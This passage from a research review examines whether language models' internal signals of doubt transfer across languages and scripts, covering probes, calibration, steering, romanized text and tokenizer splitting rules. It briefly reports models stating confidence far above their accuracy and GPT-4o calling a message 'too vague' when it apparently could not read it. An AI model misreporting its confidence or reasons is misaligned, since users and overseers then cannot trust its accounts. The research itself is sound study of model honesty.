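Calibration transferred less reliably. On Llama's Russian trivia answers, the English probe had a calibration error of 52 points, compared with 13 in English, although its AUROC was 0.74. The study links such errors to differences in the model's accuracy between languages, but Llama's accuracy was only 21 points lower in Russian, which is too little to explain the whole error. Another likely cause is that Russian text puts h in a somewhat different region, which adds a similar amount to every score and so raises all the probabilities without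 changing their order.

When the probe read the end of the answer, it gave the most weight to middle layers. When the researchers checked this by removing three neighboring layers at a time, removing middle layers hurt results most, and removing some late layers improved results in unseen languages. The usual explanation, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results, is that languages share more in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, so a probe that relies on late layers learns features of its training language. However, a probe with equal weights on all layers did about as well, because each layer passes on most of what it receives.

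### Arabic and mixed Hindi and English

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic, using 772 TruthfulQA questions in both languages. It used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. The network's inputs were how much the model's activity changed from layer to layer, attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on), and token probabilities.

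| AUROC | English detector, English answers | English detector, Arabic answers | Arabic detector, Arabic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Detectors trained and tested on Arabic averaged 0.75, slightly above the 0.72 for detectors trained and tested on English, so the signal is about as readable in Arabic as in English. But the English-trained detectors averaged only 0.63 on Arabic answers, and they failed completely on ALLaM and SILMA, the two models whose developers focused on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suspect that heavy training on Arabic weakened the alignment between the two languages. Each test set had fewer than 200 questions, so individual scores could be off by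 about 0.08 either way.

The evidence for Hindi is weaker. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) applied English and Hindi probes to artificial "Hinglish", made by replacing up to 40% of the content words in Hindi text with English ones. The English probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 and the Hindi probes 0.94 to 0.99. The models answered from a supplied passage, and an answer counted as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. By that measure, Mistral gave only 17 faithful answers to 2,242 Hindi questions. A correct answer in English to a Hindi question would have counted as fabricated, so the probes may partly have detected the language of the answer.

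### Questions that have no answer

A model can also fail to notice that a question is unanswerable. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs’ Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, built three sets of material to study this:

- Questions with a true or false premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?"
- Questions about real people, places, events and works, and about invented ones.
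- True and false statements.

The premise questions cover eight languages, including Thai, Lao and Khmer, which each have their own script. None of the sets includes Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer.

| Premise questions, Qwen2.5 7B, layer 19 of 28 | English probe (% correct) | Own-language probe (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
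| English | 89 | 89 |
| Indonesian | 85 | 85 |
| Malay | 83 | 86 |
| Vietnamese | 81 | 84 |
| Chinese | 83 | 88 |
| Thai | 79 | 85 |
| Khmer | 79 | 81 |

The probe trained on English scores 89% in English and 79% in Khmer, but a probe trained on Khmer reaches only 81%. Most of the drop therefore comes from a weaker signal in Khmer rather than a failure to transfer. In Thai, most of the drop comes from a failure to transfer, since training the probe on Thai recovers 6 of the 10 points lost.

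These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the published figures imply that only about a quarter of the questions had a false premise. A probe that always answered "true premise" would therefore score around 75%. On a version with equal numbers of true and false premises, where guessing gives 50%, probes on the larger Qwen2.5 14B peaked at about 72%.

Transfer clearly failed at layer 3, where a probe trained on Chinese scored 91% in Chinese but 25–28% in the other six languages in the table. Those low scores would be expected if the probe labeled nearly every question in those languages a false premise. The states h for those languages all lay on one side of the probe's boundary.

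### Mapping one language onto another

If the model's states for different languages differ mainly in position, researchers can correct for this without retraining the model or the probe. Xiao and colleagues tried two corrections. In the invented example below, each state has only two numbers, and the English probe labels a premise true if the first number is above 2.

| Question | English state | Hindi state, case 1 | Hindi state, case 2 |
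| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, true premise | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| B, true premise | (3, 3) | (0, 4) | (3, 3) |
| C, false premise | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| D, false premise | (1, 3) | (−2, 4) | (3, 1) |

In case 1, the probe labels all four Hindi premises false, so it gets two right. Mean shifting fixes this by adding the difference between the average English state, (2, 2), and the average Hindi state, (−1, 3), to each Hindi state. The difference is (3, −1), so question A's Hindi state becomes (0, 2) + (3, −1) = (3, 1), which is its English state. The same shift also turns the other three questions' Hindi states into their English states.

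Mean shifting adds the same amount to every score of a linear probe, so it can improve accuracy but not AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In case 1, A and B already had higher first numbers than C and D, so the order was right.

In case 2, Hindi stores the two numbers in the opposite order. Both averages are (2, 2), so shifting does nothing, and the probe misjudges A and D. Linear projection looks for a matrix W that brings the Hindi states as close as possible to the English states of the same questions:

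W = the matrix that minimizes Σ |English state − Hindi state × W|²

Here W has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two numbers. For A, the first new number is 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 and the second is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, which gives (3, 1). After the swap, the English probe gets all four right.

In the real models, mean shifting helped most in early layers. In a test with English, Chinese and Thai, mean shifting raised accuracy on other languages from 53.1% to 75.6% at layer 4, but only from 85.3% to 86.5% at layer 17. Averages from unrelated questions worked nearly as well as averages from translations. Linear projection needs translated pairs, but a few hundred were enough. With it, transferred probes performed almost as well as probes trained in the target language.

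Projection is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it seems. Applying the mapping W and then the English probe amounts to fitting a new Hindi probe that reproduces the English probe's scores on translated questions. This works for detecting false premises because a false premise stays false in translation. But if a model can recall a year in English and not in Hindi, this method would label the Hindi question "known" as well.

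*MultiHaluDet* (2026) has a similar limit. Its test data consists of English question–answer pairs translated into French, Bangla and Amharic, each with its original label. Such data can show whether a model's internal states differ between true and false answers in Amharic, but not whether the model would have fabricated the false ones.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to translate questions between pairs of languages, without using answers or labels. After Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on Khmer and English, average probe accuracy at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. On the questions about real and invented names, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in Chinese and changed by less than half a point in the other four languages. These are gains in probe accuracy and do not show that the models declined more unanswerable questions.

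### What else a probe may detect

A probe can score well by recognizing hard questions, even if it detects nothing about the particular answer. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about famous people correctly and 20% of questions about obscure people, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether the person is famous gets an AUROC of 0.80, which is as good as the own-language probes in *Shared Doubt*. It would also transfer well across languages, because a person who is famous in one language is usually famous in others.

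One comparison in *Shared Doubt* suggests that this is not the full explanation. On English trivia, an English probe had an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen3 when it read the end of the question, and 0.78 for both when it read the end of the answer. The answer therefore adds information that the question lacks. Some of that information could still be superficial, such as whether the answer is a date or a name, if the model gets dates wrong more often.

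Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the signal for truth also depends on the task. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they labeled negated statements almost exactly backwards, marking the true ones false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

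Even in the middle layers, probes trained on simple facts failed on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, although a probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. Adding a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A probe trained on English may therefore perform poorly on Hindi because the prompts differ. Poulis and colleagues studied statements given to the model, not its own answers, so their results limit what a probe can establish but do not rule out a shared signal for doubt.

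*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a probe could misclassify a memorized misconception as knowledge in any language.

### Whether the model uses the signal

In *Shared Doubt*, the models also said how confident they were, using the language of the question. The table averages results across both models and both question sets.

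| AUROC | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own-language probe | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The probe and the token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well in Japanese as in English, but the model's stated confidence does so less well in both languages. The probe's lead over stated confidence is 0.08 in English and 0.12 in Japanese, partly because the probe was trained on labeled answers. Qwen3's stated confidence on trivia was also far too high, at roughly 90% in English and 84% in Japanese, while its accuracy was 26% and 12%. In both languages, stated confidence fails to express the uncertainty that can be measured inside the model, and the effects are worse in Japanese because more of the answers are wrong.

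Xiao and colleagues tested whether models use the signal by telling them that a question might contain a false premise. With this hint, Qwen2.5 7B improved on false-premise questions from 31% to 42% in English, from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese and from 8% to 12% in Khmer. They conclude that models don't fully use the information they represent. The hint could also have made the models more likely to reject any premise, so a fair test would count how often they rejected true ones after receiving it.

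Stronger evidence comes from changing the signal and observing the effect. Activation steering does this by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity as it runs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, which shows that internal confidence can drive abstention. However, the researchers built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. Steering could therefore directly change the decision to answer without changing the model's estimate of what it knows.

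Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, distinguished confident errors from uncertain ones on 4,000 trivia questions. They sampled five more answers to each question and called an error confident if the same wrong answer appeared at least four times, and uncertain if it appeared at most twice. They then steered three models toward "unknown".

| Rise in abstention (percentage points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
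| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but had little effect on confident errors. Strengthening an existing signal would therefore do little to help a model that makes the same mistake every time it answers in Hindi. Here too, most of the examples of "unknown" were questions on which the model already abstained.

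Sadeghi and Becker also found that the direction that best detects truthfulness works poorly for changing it. When both directions had the same side effect on unrelated text, it shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the average internal states for true and false answers did. A probe can therefore transfer from English to Arabic even if the direction that drives abstention does not.

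### Locating the fault

If a model abstains properly in English but fabricates answers in Hindi, probes trained separately on each language can narrow down the cause.

| English probe on Hindi answers | Hindi probe on Hindi answers | Most likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | Expression: the model has the signal but does not act on it |
| Fails | Works | The signal lies in a different direction, which training in English may not have connected to abstention |
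| Fails | Fails | Self-assessment: the model does not clearly represent whether its answer is right |

Missing knowledge can occur alongside the pattern in any row. The Japanese results mostly fit the first row, except that Llama's trivia answers are closer to the second. The Arabic results for ALLaM and SILMA fit the second row. The Khmer results tentatively fit the third, although the Khmer probes detected false premises rather than wrong answers.

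Steering could test the first two rows. Researchers would derive one "unknown" direction from English questions and another from Hindi questions, then apply each while the model answers in Hindi. If both directions increased abstention on questions the model cannot answer, and a random direction of the same strength did not, the link from doubt to abstention would work in Hindi, and the problem would be that the model's own signal is too weak to trigger abstention. If only the Hindi direction worked, English training could have missed that direction. If neither worked, the model might be unable to turn doubt into the Hindi words for "I don't know", even if a probe can detect the doubt.

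## The same language written in two scripts

Languages with two writing systems allow a cleaner test of script than comparing English with Hindi. Serbian speakers write the same words in Latin or Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other letter by letter. Many Hindi and Arabic speakers also type their languages in Latin letters. If a model abstains properly in Devanagari but fabricates answers to the same Hindi questions in Latin letters, differences in grammar or vocabulary cannot explain the failure.

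### What still changes with the script

The amount of training text still differs between scripts, partly because of how developers clean their data. They run web pages through software that identifies the language, and discard pages with low confidence scores. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) describes a test on India's 22 official languages. The program that did best on native scripts identified only 71.5% of the romanized samples correctly, so such filters probably remove a lot of romanized text.

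Serbian has a standard spelling in both scripts, but romanized Urdu has none. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) lists "kia", "kya" and "keeya" as spellings of the word for "what". The number of tokens also changes with the script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one tokenizer built for Indian languages produces 1.84 times as many tokens for romanized text.

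The people who write in each script may also differ, and they may ask different questions. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) surveyed opinions of Arabic in Latin letters. People who saw it as a practical workaround most often cited convenience, such as faster typing, but some mentioned writers who cannot read Arabic script. In Chinese, simplified characters suggest a writer from mainland China, and traditional characters suggest one from Taiwan. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) uses this contrast to test models for regional bias. Because script is tied to region, Chinese is a poor choice for isolating the effect of script.

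### Four Turkic languages

Some of these differences can be useful because the script with more text is not always Latin. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) gave models from 2024 the same school exam questions in two scripts. Software converted the questions from one script to the other with almost no errors. The word counts come from FineWeb 2, a large collection of web text.

| Language (other script) | Millions of words, Latin / other | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, % right, Latin / other | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
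| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crimean Tatar (Cyrillic) | 21 / 2 | 80.0 / 66.1 | 61.8 / 47.6 | 49.8 / 43.5 |
| Uzbek (Cyrillic) | 617 / 492 | 68.6 / 67.9 | 50.4 / 51.1 | 36.9 / 39.4 |
| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 0 / 1,837 | 78.0 / 82.7 | 54.1 / 64.3 | 46.3 / 58.5 |
| Uyghur (Arabic) | Not in the collection | 64.5 / 70.8 | 53.4 / 56.1 | 36.0 / 42.2 |

Crimean Tatar and Kazakh are both written in Latin and Cyrillic letters, but all three models did better with Latin letters in Crimean Tatar and worse with them in Kazakh. Accuracy was higher in the script with more text, and in Uzbek, where both scripts have similar amounts, the scores were also similar. Nearly all Uyghur text is in Arabic script, and the models did better in that script, except for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 28% in Arabic script, close to guessing, and 41% in Latin letters.

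Turkish may also partly explain the Crimean Tatar result, since the two languages are closely related and Turkish has plenty of text in Latin letters. Isbarov and colleagues found that almost all of the models' answers to Crimean Tatar questions mixed Turkish and Crimean Tatar.

Romanizing questions in Indian languages does little by itself to improve factual recall. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency*, tested open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on questions in three forms: native script, romanized, and native script with English content words mixed in. Mixing in English words raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points over both other forms, while romanizing alone helped much less. The models apparently had the facts but could not retrieve them from Indian-language words in either script.

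### Sorting real health messages

Models do clearly worse on romanized text in the most detailed study of the subject. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with an Indian nonprofit that receives WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers. They sampled 3,153 messages, of which 321 were in English, 1,058 in native script and 1,774 in romanized form. The other languages were Hindi, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Kannada and Telugu. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were romanized.

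Eight models sorted each message into "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information", following written rules and a list of emergency symptoms. Human annotators supplied the correct labels, and they agreed on 87.5% of the 200 messages that they labeled independently.

The study scores the models with F1, which combines a label's precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

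The reported score is the average F1 across the three labels, weighted by the number of messages with each label. For two models, the team also had GPT-4o rewrite the messages in another script or language before the models sorted them.

| Weighted F1 (%) | GPT-4o | Qwen3 80B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native-script messages | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized messages converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
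| Romanized messages translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Native-script messages translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |

All eight models scored lowest on romanized messages. Among the five strongest, the average gap between native and romanized messages was 1 to 8 points, and in Nepali it reached 24 points for one model. Since the models scored lower on Latin spelling than on Devanagari and the other Indian scripts, non-Latin letters as such cannot be the source of the difficulty.

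Different people wrote the native and romanized messages, so part of the gap could come from what they wrote about. The conversion results are stronger evidence because they compare the same messages before and after conversion. GPT-4o gained 4.2 points from its own rewriting, so it could read many of these messages well enough to convert them but did not fully use that ability when sorting them directly. The rewriting probably also tidied up the spelling, which would account for part of the gain.

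To keep the content fixed, Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 mostly English prompts from HealthBench, a public test of health conversations, into both scripts. On average, five models scored 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. Some of that drop may come from poorer translations. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) found that a model translating English straight into romanized text invented more content than one that translated into native script before converting the letters.

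### Stability and understanding

Labels for romanized messages were also less stable. When the team ran Qwen3 32B at five temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random), its labels changed more often for romanized text than for native script, in both the real messages and HealthBench. Models also disagreed more on romanized messages. The four strongest gave the same label to 56.8% of them, compared with 66.5% of native-script messages.

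To find out whether the models had understood the messages, the team had GPT-5.1 read Qwen3 32B's reasoning on the romanized messages that Qwen had labeled wrongly. Qwen had understood 73% of these messages in Hindi but only 26% in Telugu. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.1's judgments about 86% of the time.

Some of the gap remained even when the model had understood a HealthBench prompt in both scripts. On those prompts, F1 was 74.8% in native script, the same as in English, and 70.9% in romanized text. The gap was 2.0 points in Hindi and 11.2 in Kannada, while in Punjabi F1 was slightly higher for romanized text.

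### "Insufficient information" as abstention

Only 2.4% of the real messages, or about 76, were too vague to sort. The models chose "insufficient information" far more often, so they were mostly using the label to abstain.

| Average of four models (%) | English | Native script | Romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies labeled "emergency" | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergencies labeled "non-emergency" | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
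| Emergencies labeled "insufficient information" | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergencies labeled "non-emergency" | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergencies labeled "emergency" | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergencies labeled "insufficient information" | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Vague messages labeled "insufficient information" | 69.2 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The models abstained unnecessarily on non-emergencies twice as often in romanized text as in native script, but caught almost the same share of vague messages. The label therefore separates vague messages from clear ones less well in romanized text. Its AUROC as a yes-or-no signal is about 0.69 in native script and 0.64 to 0.67 in romanized text, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 in English. These values are rough because there were so few vague messages.

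For emergencies, the extra caution was partly an improvement. The models recognized nearly as many emergencies in romanized text as in native script, and they dismissed fewer of them as non-emergencies, which is the most dangerous mistake. With abstentions counted as zero, the net score for emergencies was 50 in romanized text and 46 in native script, while the score for non-emergencies was 60 and 80, respectively. These models mainly became more hesitant, whereas many of the models tested in other languages were too confident when they did worse.

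The models' stated reasons for abstaining were not always accurate. The abstention label means that the message lacks detail, and none of the three labels let a model report that it could not read the message. GPT-4o called a romanized Hindi question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy "too vague", although it correctly labeled similar questions in English and Marathi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reported its own difficulty more often. When it mislabeled romanized messages, its explanations included "appears regional" 37 times and "without translation" 17 times. When it was right, the first phrase appeared once and the second never appeared.

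The abstentions still helped identify messages that needed a second look. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o reconsider only the 24% of messages it had labeled "insufficient information", after rewriting them in cleaned-up native script. Its F1 on romanized messages rose from 75.9% to 82.5%, and the share of emergencies it caught from 64% to 69%. When it applied the same procedure to every message, it caught only 52% of emergencies.

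### Shared features and separate units

Studies of models' internal activity seem to disagree about whether two scripts of one language share the same processing. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested Serbian with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. Karne measured how far the active features for two sentences overlap:

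overlap = features active for both / features active for at least one

The overlap between the same sentence written in Latin and Cyrillic averaged 0.58. If each version activated 100 features, the two would share about 73. Unrelated sentences in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.28. A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script had an overlap of 0.54, so rewording changed the features slightly more than switching scripts did. Each sentence had nearly the same number of tokens in both scripts. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The test used only 30 sets of sentences.

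Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They searched Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models for units (single neurons or autoencoder features) that are active mainly for one language, testing native script and software-romanized text separately. The two sets of units mostly overlapped by less than 0.3, and the units for romanized text had almost nothing in common with those for English. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanized text fairly well.

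Much of the disagreement comes from which units the studies count. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond mainly to one language, which leaves out units that respond to a meaning in any language. In an invented example, a Hindi sentence activates 100 units in each script. The same 75 units respond to its meaning in both scripts. The other 25 in each script are specific to Hindi, and only 5 of them are active in both. The overlap, meaning shared units divided by all units active in either script, is 80/120, or 0.67, over all units and 5/45, or 0.11, over the Hindi-specific ones.

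Experiments by Verma and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers replaced the activity of units in a small Llama model with those units' average activity on English text. When they did this to units specific to Hindi in Devanagari, the model switched to writing English. Doing the same to units that respond to Hindi in both scripts had little effect. The units tied to one script therefore seem to control which language the model writes, rather than the meaning of the text.

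The materials also differ. Serbian speakers regularly use both scripts, whereas software that romanizes Hindi by fixed rules produces spellings that few people type, so a model has had less chance to learn that such text is Hindi. Applying both measures to Serbian and romanized Hindi in one model would show how much this difference matters.

### A Latin form before other scripts

When a model writes a word in a non-Latin script, a Latin spelling of that word often appears in its earlier layers first. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) named this latent romanization in *RomanLens*. They applied the model's output step to earlier layers, much as Zhou and colleagues did to measure confidence. When Llama 2 translated "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanized word *darwaza* appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari letters.

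They also copied the model's internal state for one word into a prompt about another word. A state from a romanized prompt carried over the word's meaning almost exactly as well as one from a native-script prompt. This agrees with the Serbian result that meaning is largely shared between scripts.

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) also reports latent romanization when Llama and Aya models convert words between non-Latin scripts, such as Malayalam and Cyrillic. Finding a Latin form inside a model does not prove that the model needs it to produce the word. The readings are also imprecise, because they apply the model's output step to earlier layers when it is designed for the last one.

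Their evidence about what determines a model's output script is more direct. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team replaced the activity of five heads during romanized Hindi prompts with activity recorded from Devanagari prompts. The model then answered in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Replacing five random heads never had this effect. Heads found with Hindi and Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian. Switching from Devanagari to Latin was harder, and the team suggests Latin is the model's default script.

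All these results can be true of one model. Its middle layers would represent meaning similarly for both scripts, while other units encode which script is in use. A few heads in the later layers would then select the output letters. The claim that Latin spelling is a necessary step remains in doubt, since nobody has shown that blocking it stops a model from writing in Devanagari.

The implications for honesty depend on whether signals of doubt belong to the shared part. If they do, a probe trained on Devanagari answers should also work on romanized ones. The five heads lie between layers 20 and 30 of 32, where Zhou and colleagues found that calibration outside English starts to decline. Producing another script might therefore disturb the model's confidence, but this cannot fully explain the decline, because calibration also worsened in languages written in Latin letters.

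### Calibration and fabrication in two scripts

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured calibration error or fabrication on the same questions in two scripts of one language. Zhou and colleagues tested Hindi and Arabic in both native and romanized form but did not label which results came from which script. Singh counted 24.2% of Llama 3.1's answers as faithful in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish, but the Hinglish text replaced Hindi words with English ones, so the two versions differed in vocabulary as well as script.

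Researchers could measure calibration with the existing Turkic exams. The questions are multiple-choice, so researchers can read the probability an open model assigns to each option, and the Kazakh set has 700 questions in each script. If Latin letters themselves improve calibration, models should be better calibrated in Latin script in both Kazakh and Crimean Tatar. If the amount of training text matters more, models should be better calibrated on the Cyrillic Kazakh questions.

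Serbian would suit a test of fabrication and abstention. Researchers could ask factual questions in both scripts, convert all the answers into one script, and then count how often the model invents an answer or says "I don't know" (*ne znam* in Latin letters, *не знам* in Cyrillic). Converting the answers before checking them would avoid a problem in the existing fabrication studies, where the detector's accuracy differs between scripts.

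## Tokenization and spelling in Arabic, Hebrew and Devanagari

A script can affect a language model through its spelling, which determines how much of a word is written, and through the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Arabic and Hebrew leave out most short vowels. Devanagari includes its vowels, but many tokenizers handle its vowel signs badly. Either problem can make a model less accurate, and the model also becomes less honest if its confidence does not fall with its accuracy.

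### What the spelling leaves out

Arabic letters stand mainly for consonants and long vowels. Writers can mark short vowels above or below the letters but normally don't, so *ktb* can spell *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books"). In Hebrew, *spr* can likewise be *sefer* ("book") or *sapar* ("barber"). Readers work out the word from context. *Take the Hint* (2023), a paper on restoring Arabic vowel marks, reports that almost all text in Modern Standard Arabic lacks these marks and that native speakers find it more natural to read without them.

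Hebrew vowel points appear mainly in dictionaries, poetry and children's books, according to *A Language Modeling Approach to Diacritic-Free Hebrew TTS* (2024). Elsewhere, as *D-Nikud* (2024) notes, writers add only an occasional point where the context doesn't make the word clear. *Restoring Hebrew Diacritics Without a Dictionary* (Gershuni and Pinter, 2021) says that the missing points leave many words in ordinary text ambiguous, which lowers the performance of language software.

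In *Neural Arabic Text Diacritization* (2019), adding vowel marks to the translation data raised the number of distinct word forms from 224,000 to 402,000, about 1.8 marked forms for each unmarked one. This ratio is a rough guide because a program added the marks, so its errors may inflate the count, and some of the forms differ only in a grammatical ending.

Arabic and Hebrew also build many words by fitting a three-consonant root into a pattern. The Arabic root *k-t-b*, which relates to writing, gives *maktūb* ("written"), spelled *mktwb*. Tokens are unbroken stretches of text, so any token that contains all three root consonants of this word must also contain the *w* between *t* and *b*.

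Devanagari does not have this ambiguity. Each consonant letter includes a short *a*, and writers attach a sign to the consonant to show any other vowel. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, classes these signs as "marks" rather than letters. This classification is reasonable, but it causes problems for tokenizers designed for words made only of letters.

### How a tokenizer learns its tokens

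Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The training program starts with text stored as bytes. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Hebrew letter takes two, and a Devanagari letter or vowel sign takes three. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighboring units in a large collection of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full.

Suppose a tiny collection contains "that" 10 times, "the" 8 times and "hat" 5 times.

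| Merge | "that" | "the" | "hat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | t · h · a · t | t · h · e | h · a · t |
| t + h (18 times) | th · a · t | th · e | h · a · t |
| a + t (15 times) | th · at | th · e | h · at |
| th + at (10 times) | that | th · e | h · at |

If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, "that" becomes a single token and the two rarer words need two tokens each. Words from a language with little text in the collection are split into more tokens for the same reason. This also happens between scripts of the same language. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, found that GPT-4o's tokenizer needs fewer tokens for Serbian in Latin letters, the script that dominates Serbian web pages, than in Cyrillic.

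Before any merging, a splitting rule divides the text into chunks, and the program never merges across chunk boundaries. Developers use the rule to keep words apart, so that "the cat" cannot become one token.

### A rule that counts only letters

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, splits text using a rule that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, show that this rule cuts a Devanagari word at every vowel sign. For example, the word *nepālī* ("Nepali") has three consonant letters and three vowel signs, and the rule cuts it at each of those signs.

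| Splitting rule | Chunks in *nepālī* | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters only (GPT-2) | na · e · pa · ā · la · ī | 6 |
| Letters only, but one other character may come first (Llama 3) | na · e+pa · ā+la · ī | 4 |
| Letters and marks (GPT-4o) | nepālī | 1 |

Each chunk needs at least one token, so the rule sets a minimum number of tokens per word that more training text cannot lower. For Nepali, Regmi and colleagues calculated a minimum of 4.67 with GPT-2's rule and 1.14 with a rule that also counts marks.

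They then trained two tokenizers on the same text, half Nepali and half English, changing only the rule. The letters-only tokenizer used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the corrected one used 1.58. In Hindi the figures were 3.36 and 1.32. The correction made English tokenization about 2% less efficient, because Nepali words took up some of the vocabulary.

Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% barely improved the letters-only tokenizer, from 4.84 to 4.76 tokens per word, while the corrected tokenizer improved from 1.97 to 1.47. The team had first blamed a shortage of Nepali text, which is the usual explanation for high token counts. A developer with the wrong rule could spend a lot of money collecting Nepali text and gain almost nothing in efficiency.

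Regmi and colleagues classified 1,345 of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found a letters-only rule in 63.3% of them, and these models accounted for 72.5% of downloads. Many of these models may never process Devanagari, so the figures measure exposure to the problem rather than harm.

The count also combines two versions of the rule. Llama 3's milder version lets a vowel sign join the consonant after it, as in the second row of the table. This allows its tokenizer to use 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the supposed minimum of 4.67. Among the most common rules in the team's wider count of all model types, 756 models had the milder version and 325 had GPT-2's.

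The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 treat combining marks as part of a word, but those of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the Llama 3 family do not. Much of the evidence on calibration in Hindi comes from the models that do not. Treating marks as part of a word doesn't by itself keep token counts low. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer does this too but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

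To see whether the rule affects the language model, the team trained three small models and measured how well they predicted new Nepali text, in bits per byte (lower is better). With the same number of training tokens, the model with the corrected rule scored 0.390 and the letters-only model scored 0.408. But the corrected model's tokens were longer, so it trained on about 59% more text. A third model, which used the letters-only rule but trained on as much text as the corrected one, scored 0.393. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from fitting more text into the same number of training tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, and the team did not test the models on factual questions or measure their confidence.

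Ordinary Arabic and Hebrew text mostly avoids the problem because it contains few marks. The letters-only rule adds no chunks to ordinary Hebrew and about 8% to ordinary Arabic. Regmi and colleagues also tested one sentence in each language with vowel marks, and the rule produced 6.5 times as many chunks as the corrected rule in Arabic and 6.1 times as many in Hebrew. A tokenizer that works well on Hebrew news could therefore break a Hebrew poem or children's book with vowel marks into tiny pieces.

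### Vowel marks and accuracy

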